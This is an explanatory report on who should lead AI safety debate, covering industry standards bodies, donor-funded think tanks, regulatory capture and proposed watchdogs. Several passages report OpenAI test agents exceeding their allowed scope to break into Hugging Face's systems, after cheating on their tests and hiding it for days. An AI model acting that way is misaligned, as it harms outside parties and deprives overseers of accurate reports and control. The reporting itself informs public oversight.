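# Who should lead the discussion of AI safety: industry bodies and donor-funded think tanks, governments, or researchers

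## What the dispute is about and which bodies it concerns

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Some harms are already happening, including discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy, and damage to workers and children. Others are in the future and may never happen, above all the catastrophic risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Much of the public discussion of these dangers takes place in bodies that AI companies run or that wealthy technology founders fund. Critics say this lets private interests choose which risks are taken seriously and which rules are considered. Defenders reply that these bodies have expertise that governments lack, and that they did the work when almost nobody else would. In practice, the dispute is over who answers when a legislature or a newspaper asks what is dangerous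 about AI and what to do about it, and who pays the people answering.

On 30 September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on threats from AI agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks without constant supervision. The subcommittee held it because OpenAI's own test agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the witnesses included Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by models; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project; a Georgetown law professor; and an executive of the industrial security firm Dragos. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was invited but declined.

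The AI specialists are funded in different ways. METR runs on donations, including some from individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and AI companies give it access to their models and the tokens (units of model use) it needs for testing. The AI Futures Project also runs on charitable donations. Apollo started under a nonprofit sponsor, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records an early grant from the foundation now named Coefficient Giving. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was converting into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter, and cited growing market demand for its research and testing. The senators heard from no frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable general-purpose models, but METR and Apollo can do little of their testing unless such companies give them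 access.

The New York City Council can subpoena witnesses. At a council hearing in October, senior representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath, as did former researchers from three of those companies, according to *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was subpoenaed but did not attend.

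### Five kinds of body

The organisations in the dispute differ in who pays for them and who can tell them what to do.

| Kind of body | Who pays | Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-run body | Member companies | The same companies | Frontier Model Forum |
| Company-funded advocacy group | AI companies and their investors | Its own officers, who need that money | Leading the Future; Public First Action |
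| Donor-funded think tank | Wealthy individuals and their foundations | Its own board | Future of Life Institute; AI Futures Project |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Ministers or agency heads | UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Scientific panel or society | Governments (panels); members and conference fees (societies) | Expert authors, or elected officers | International AI Safety Report; Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence |

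Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety practices. Leading the Future, which fights state AI laws, is a super PAC, a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose its donors. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First Action campaigns for regulation and has received money from Anthropic. The two government institutes test advanced models. The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

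METR and Apollo don't fit the table well, because they are testers more than think tanks, and a company can have power over a tester without paying it. When METR investigated the July break-in, OpenAI set the terms and limited the inquiry to one week of a two-month episode, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

Critics usually complain that the discussion is "industry-led", a term that covers both control by companies and funding by founders, though the two can favour opposite policies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No frontier company stopped. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development in his essay *We Must Pace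 the Frontier*, but still held that slowing down "made little sense back then". *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, drafts domestic regulation to delay models above a given level of capability. According to The Indian Express, most AI companies have lobbied against government regulation, and Anthropic is one of the few exceptions.

Industry and donor-funded groups overlap, though. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and also led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. The companies also disagree with each other. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes the head of the Canadian developer Cohere accusing the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia calling their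 warnings irresponsible. Critics of "industry" leadership therefore need to specify which companies or donors they object to and what those companies or donors stand to gain.

### Agenda-setting and capture

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems and remedies people discuss, rather than over the final decision. Regulatory capture is a more serious accusation. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as industry influence on policymakers that causes a policy outcome against the public interest. By this definition, a bad law that industry did not influence is not capture, and neither is lobbying that fails or produces a good law. The paper considers some industry participation desirable because regulators need industry's technical knowledge.

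On this account, agenda-setting is one of 15 mechanisms that can lead to capture, alongside lobbying, hiring former officials and funding academics. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy from universities, government and civil society. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. The interviews are good evidence of what informed observers worry about, but much weaker evidence of how often those worries come true, because they measured opinion and the sample was small.

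The definition also complicates the dispute over think tanks, because capture requires industry influence. A billionaire who funds research on human extinction but owns no stake in the companies under discussion may shape the agenda a great deal without that counting as capture. Critics who accuse donor-funded think tanks of capture therefore need to show a commercial interest behind the donation, or else argue that private wealth should not have so large a say in public questions, which is a different complaint.

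The classic model of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who treated regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) as something industries acquire for their own benefit. The state can pay firms subsidies, fix prices, hold back substitutes and keep out new competitors. A few companies with a great deal at stake will organise and offer politicians votes and money in return. Members of the public mostly will not, because each bears only a small share of the cost. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. On this model, the leading AI companies will ask for strict rules, especially licences, because they can afford to comply and start-ups cannot.

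Later scholars added the opposite case, in which companies lobby to weaken or prevent rules. Legislators may underfund an agency, regulators may leave a law unenforced, or a weak federal rule may override stronger state ones. Wei and colleagues count these outcomes as capture, and they observe that most commentators on AI still use the term only in Stigler's sense. They also question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, since companies make them when it suits their interests.

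Anthropic's policy proposal of June 2026 is a useful test of the older model. It would make outside testing compulsory and let a government agency block or withdraw dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that the duties would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic that training takes) and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A new firm would be exempt, which does not fit well with a plan to crush start-ups, though the duties would begin to apply to a rival at about the time it became a serious competitor. In The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* the policy writer Aditya Sinha argues that this kind of certification fixes the ranking of companies as it stands on the day it starts. He also concedes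 that the capture theory has a difficulty, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March and companies do not usually capture a regulator that is punishing them.

Sinha's concession shows less than it seems to, because a company can want a favourable regime and fail to get it. But failure matters under the two-part definition. Congress had not enacted Anthropic's proposal by the end of November 2026, so critics of strict rules could point at most to an attempt at capture. The lack of binding federal rules is an actual outcome, and it may count as weak-rule capture if the public interest required such rules. People who think catastrophic risk is real will tend to say that it did, while those who think the risk is marketing will see capture in the proposal instead, and the term "capture" cannot settle that disagreement.

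### Four senses of "lead"

Leading the discussion of AI safety can mean naming the problems, doing the research, writing the standards or enforcing them, and each has different requirements. Almost anyone with an audience can name a problem. Research on the newest models requires computing power and access to the models, and the companies that develop them control that access. Standards require technical knowledge and enough agreement that developers follow them. The Frontier Model Forum works on shared practices, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards authority of their own.

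Enforcement takes legal power. The White House has favoured a "morally binding" safety pledge from the companies. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, who dismissed the pledge because the companies could stop being morally bound. Courts can enforce too. Liu reports that a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law the day before the Senate hearing and asked for an injunction to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

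It is consistent to want company scientists to do much of the research and a public agency to do all of the enforcing, and several people in this dispute hold roughly that view. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, proposes that Congress authorise a self-regulatory organisation under the Commerce Department. Such an organisation is a private body that sets and enforces rules for an industry. Nguyen also wants AI companies to disclose what they pay the outside reviewers who test them.

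But the four roles affect one another, because whoever names the problems can end up writing part of the standard. Anthropic's June proposal would have outside testers examine four areas: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Job losses are covered in a separate document. The testing list does not include discrimination or privacy, so an agency that adopted it unchanged would have no reason to test for them.

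### From the first institutes to 2026

The donor-funded bodies came first. Eliezer Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 with money from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research grants in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI. In 2023 companies and governments set up bodies of their own. Four companies announced the Frontier Model Forum in July. In November the British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, launched the institute now named the AI Security Institute, and commissioned the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report. The United States announced its own institute, the forerunner of CAISI, the same week.

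An incident in the summer of 2026 intensified the dispute over who should lead the discussion of AI safety. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. Painter told the Senate that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and data. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days hiding it. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident on 21 July. Most of what the public knows about it comes from OpenAI and from three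 outside researchers whom OpenAI let into its offices.

Later that month, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to help pace the development of automated AI research. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making models act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Within days, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill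 to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei called for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said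 the details needed work (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*).

Dave Karpf objected more to Amodei proposing the plan than to the plan itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepted that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

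Amodei partly answered that objection in a second essay on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he asked for a law letting public authorities stop the training or release of models that fail safety standards, and for a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic also moved the start of its next big training run from November to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, and said it would wait longer if the improvements fell short, which Anthropic itself would judge.

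## The case for safety bodies run by the AI companies

Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run gives competitors extra weeks to catch up. Supporters of industry-run bodies start from this problem. Suppose proper testing delayed each new model by a month. Every company might accept the delay if its rivals did too, but none wants to go first. Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes a commercial and geopolitical race in which the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. A shared body could set one rule for all the companies and check that each of them followed it.

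In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits on capability until researchers can better understand and monitor what models do, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. His main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Two companies can compare their figures only if they test on the same text and count tokens the same way. Somebody has to settle those details, which standards bodies do routinely and legislatures rarely do.

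The companies also have the models, the computing power and many of the engineers who understand systems of this size. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people pushing the frontier and that standards had to come from a partnership between the two, Scripps News reported. CAISI, the federal testing institute, has had trouble keeping a director. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had dropped its original choice because he once worked for Anthropic. A government that rules out people from frontier companies will struggle to staff an institute that tests frontier models. But the government's disadvantage is partly a political choice. Congress could give CAISI more money and a legal right to examine models, so the argument from expertise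 is mostly about who can do the job now.

Hassabis argues for using industry money because a testing body needs first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. It would hire from the same small pool of people as the companies. He also expects the tests to need revision perhaps every three months, which is much faster than most legislatures can amend a law.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks that private rules usually come first. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he cites Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, which has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once rejected real-time facial recognition for police body cameras. His claim that the European Union's AI Act copied the companies' own arrangements "almost intact" is too strong, since the Act also bans some uses of AI and provides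 for large fines. He concedes that nobody independent checks whether the companies followed their procedures.

### The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

The industry has tried shared bodies before. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. The companies provided the initial money, but they promised outsiders as many board seats as they took themselves and invited universities and campaign groups to join, so the Partnership is only partly industry-run. It has mostly produced guidance and research. In a 2019 report, it found serious shortcomings in the software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and it later published a public database of AI incidents and guidelines for releasing large models safely.

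Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. Its resignation letter said that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. The two also disagreed over policy, because Access Now had come to support a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. The Partnership's report on the courts is fair evidence that it did not simply defend its funders' products, but a body can publish critical research without changing what its members do. One member's resignation is limited evidence, but it suggests that giving civil society seats on the board is not enough to give it influence over the companies.

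The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, has a narrower membership, open only to developers of frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. As of July 2026, Musk's xAI was the only major frontier company outside it, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The members pay for the Forum and govern it. They and several philanthropic donors set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. The Forum also publishes technical papers on subjects such as testing for biological risks. In 2025 its members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

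That agreement is probably the Forum's best support for the industry's case. Companies are unlikely to describe an unpatched weakness in front of campaigners and journalists, and a closed group of competitors may learn of it sooner than a public agency would. But the same privacy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the sharing works, and the Forum cannot compel its members to do anything.

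### Hassabis's proposal, step by step

Hassabis published his essay in July 2026, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. The National reports that he gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs DeepMind. The month before the essay, the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. By then he had spent months briefing the administration, European officials and the heads of rival companies.

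Under Hassabis's plan, the United States would first create a standards body as a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers at the industry's expense under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would likewise provide most of the money, and the federal government would oversee the body. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who release models for others to download and modify. Hassabis does not specify in the essay how many seats the independents would have, but he told Axios that he wanted them in the majority.

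The body would then choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. Any model above the thresholds would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether it was released openly. Models below them would be exempt. Hassabis expects this exemption to cover start-ups and universities, and it is his answer to the charge that certification would crush small firms.

At first, developers would submit frontier-class models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would measure how much a model could contribute to a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with national security tests. The body would consult the companies when designing its first tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions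 can train a model to pass without making it safer.

Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", the government would require frontier models to pass before anyone could deploy them in the US market. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies.

Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, objected that the move from voluntary to compulsory testing was uncertain. Kahn quotes him accepting the "pragmatic" case for a voluntary start but insisting on "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules. Bengio also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards. Hassabis's essay partly meets that demand, since he wants the body to encourage outside auditors. On mandatory rules, he says only that they "could quickly follow". He doesn't give a date or a measure of effectiveness, or say who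 would decide that the tests were ready. While testing remained voluntary, any company that disliked a result could stop submitting models.

The heads of the three leading companies also disagreed on the design. Amodei wanted a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release. Altman preferred a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies and use access to models and markets as leverage, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Hassabis gave the industry the largest role of the three.

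### How the federal plan became a private one

The proposal was popular at first. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, Altman called it "thoughtful", and Musk thought it was a good starting point. Even David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who generally opposes regulation of technology, saw merit in it. Kahn, citing Bloomberg, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version for the Trump administration in which the SEC would supervise the new body. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations.

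Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, attributes the failure to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk, who each spoke to Trump separately. Musk had praised the idea in public. The three were concerned about who would be chosen for the body and worried that it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up. The Journal's account relies on unnamed sources, but Politico separately reported a call in which Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea.

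The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to find a consensus within the industry before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan for a body without government oversight, which the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

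The authority would support outside testing of models before release and write guidelines for reporting safety incidents. It would also define what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice and set qualifications for auditors. The planners had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some wanted it to because they doubted CAISI had the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

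Few people seem to have the relevant experience, judging by the names under discussion. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. If Barnes took the post, she would lead a testing organisation while advising a body that helps decide who is qualified to test. According to 李's Chinese summary of the same reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the planners had not yet approached everyone on their lists.

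The authority did not appear to have launched by 5 December 2026. Pachocki's appeal in November suggests that the companies had not yet agreed on common limits by other means.

### What the authority loses without federal oversight

The first thing lost is the power to make companies take part. Federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the American public to belong to FINRA, so a broker cannot escape the rules by resigning. An AI company could decline to join the new authority or leave it. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority's enforcement powers remain unspecified. The planners do not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many open-source developers. Hassabis's original plan would also have had difficulty covering Chinese companies, but a legal condition on access to the US market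 would at least have given them a reason to submit their models. Bengio's roadmap is also lost, because a private body cannot make its own tests mandatory.

The new authority would also lack government supervision. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its disciplinary decisions. Even with this oversight, critics dispute how well FINRA protects investors. If the new authority relaxed a test because a member found it expensive, no public official would be responsible for detecting it.

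The companies also lose legal protection, which weakens their original argument about coordination. Antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to delay their products, and the head of the AI developer Cohere has already called the leading laboratories a cartel. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that were also lobbying for new regulation. Private plaintiffs have since sued over the alleged coordination. Common rules for reporting incidents may easily survive a legal challenge. An agreement to hold back models is much riskier, but companies find that precaution the hardest to take alone.

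The federal government still has some involvement. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June, companies can voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the administration later completed a framework for this. As of September, the White House had not published which models qualified or how the reviews worked, according to Scripps News.

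Gadinis thinks the companies may be better off without a federal overseer. He argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president, so the president could fire officials supervising an AI standards body at will. He prefers the example of accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a private committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for about 25 years it was in effect a club. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it reformed. In 2001 the standard-setters separated from the industry that paid for them and became full-time staff without ties to firms. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but it has no other power over the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

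The history supports starting with a private body, but it also shows how much depended on a public one. The accountants' club became independent because the SEC withheld something it wanted. The AI companies' authority would need a regulator willing to do the same. By Gadinis's own account, the accounting reform took more than 25 years, whereas Amodei was talking in September about dangers 6 to 12 months away.

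### The objection from Meta and Nvidia

Zuckerberg, in contrast to Bengio, objects that companies already have strong incentives to develop AI at a safe pace and need no coordinated intervention. Meta believes each company should answer for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Huang has likewise said that responsibility lies with each company, although he later told the journalist Ezra Klein that if laboratories could not make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". He did not explain who would decide that a laboratory could not make its models safe.

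Supporters of a shared body can respond by pointing to the July break-in, when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems even though OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep them out. Commercial incentives also work badly when the damage falls mainly on outsiders, as it would in a large cyberattack or an epidemic. Meta and Nvidia also have their own interests, since Meta competes with the three companies behind the plan and Nvidia sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown.

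The worry about concentrated power is harder to dismiss, because whoever sets the benchmarks decides which companies are tested and what counts as a pass. Open-source developers fear that they will have no part in setting them. Federal oversight and a majority of independent board members would have given those developers some protection. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk helped to stop the federal version, so their rivals are building a body to which the three men's objection applies more strongly.

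### Two sets of voluntary commitments

The Trump administration chose a looser arrangement. On 29 September it signed a one-page accord with six AI companies, in which the companies promise internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust concerns of its own. The accord says that turning the commitments into law might make sense "over time".

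King Charles III gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and on 4 December he launched ten principles named after the house. Representatives of the companies, government and academia had drafted them in confidential discussions, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a charity concerned with transatlantic relations, ran the discussions and published the principles. One principle is that "technical power confers no right to govern", and another is that only human beings should decide to kill, convict or deny someone care. Under the principles, developers should also address "potential existential risks".

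Drafting the principles took less than three months, which supports the claim that industry can move quickly. It was quick partly because the principles are not binding. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) quotes their stated aim as "not to prescribe a regulatory system", and they contain no enforcement or reporting requirement. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch, but Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that none of the companies had formally signed. The principles call for international agreement on the most dangerous cases, including biological weapons and AI that copies itself without human direction, and only governments can conclude such an agreement.

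## The case for think tanks funded by wealthy donors

Private donors had been paying for research on catastrophic risk for more than a decade when technology executives launched the Dumfries House principles in December 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page, an early gift from Elon Musk paid for the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. Defenders of donor-funded think tanks argue that hardly anyone else would have paid. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* treats the problem as a market failure, because firms have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety.

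Governments were slow too. In the interview *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, called AI safeguards a natural job for philanthropy because government would not move as fast and "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. His best example is Redwood Research, a laboratory that Coefficient helped start and gave $36 million in November 2025. When OpenAI needed outsiders to examine the July break-in at Hugging Face, Redwood was one of the two main organisations it called. Berger said Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He has an interest in saying so, but Redwood did have trained staff ready when OpenAI called.

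Donors also pay for expertise inside government. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Remco Zwetsloot recalls hiring for a Washington think tank in 2019. Many applicants understood the technology but had no policy experience, so employers found it safer to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains technologists for about 10 weeks and then pays them to work in a government office or think tank for a year or two. He argues that without such people the government has to rely on the companies. This is a good reason for Congress to have technologists on its staff, but a weaker reason for donors to pay them. Zwetsloot also says that fellowships are not a long-term solution.

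The defenders' other main point is that donors' grantees often ask for rules that companies resist. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which no frontier company followed, would have stopped the leading laboratories first. Jaan Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, yet his grant priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws, off-switches and certification of data centres, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of grant-makers. Stigler's theory of capture explains why a leading company might want licences, but it doesn't easily explain why an investor in one would pay people to campaign for an off-switch.

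### The funders and their grantees

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given to all causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (bringing people and organisations into the subject) in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and slightly more than that in August 2026 alone. Much of this money goes to laboratories, not think tanks. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

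The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Tallinn's money. Its 2025 round had twelve recommenders, and the fund expected to pay out $34.92 million, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Tallinn and the recommenders estimated how much good additional money would do at each organisation, and the fund calculated the grants from their estimates.

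In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth roughly $665 million on paper. The gift had no conditions, and part of it now serves as an endowment. The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach.

| Funder | Main source of money | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
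|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn | $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Future of Life Institute | Buterin | $26.7 million (grants on all subjects) | – |

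The figures for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are the bulletin's estimates, and its totals count some money twice. On those estimates, Coefficient provided about 70% of what the listed funders gave in 2025 and will provide a little over half in 2026. Its share is falling partly because the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on the value of an AI company, has started to give.

Four of the grantees come up repeatedly in arguments about donor influence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University, where Zwetsloot worked before he founded Horizon. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021, and that these grants together made up almost all of CSET's funding.

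RAND, a much older policy research organisation, has many other sources of money. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million for technology policy training and research, which RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy gave another $5 million, $2.5 million and $6 million in 2024; its *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records the $6 million gift. In September 2025 the foundation promised another $10 million over three years for a project that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*.

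The Center for AI Safety organised the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Open Philanthropy gave the center about $11 million in three grants over a year, beginning with the $5.16 million in *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. Horizon, the fourth grantee, became the main subject of Bordelon's article.

### Politico's investigation of October 2023

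Politico published Bordelon's investigation on 13 October 2023, while the Senate was preparing to write AI legislation. Horizon was then paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three main allies of Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting an AI licensing law with Josh Hawley, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress and federal agencies.

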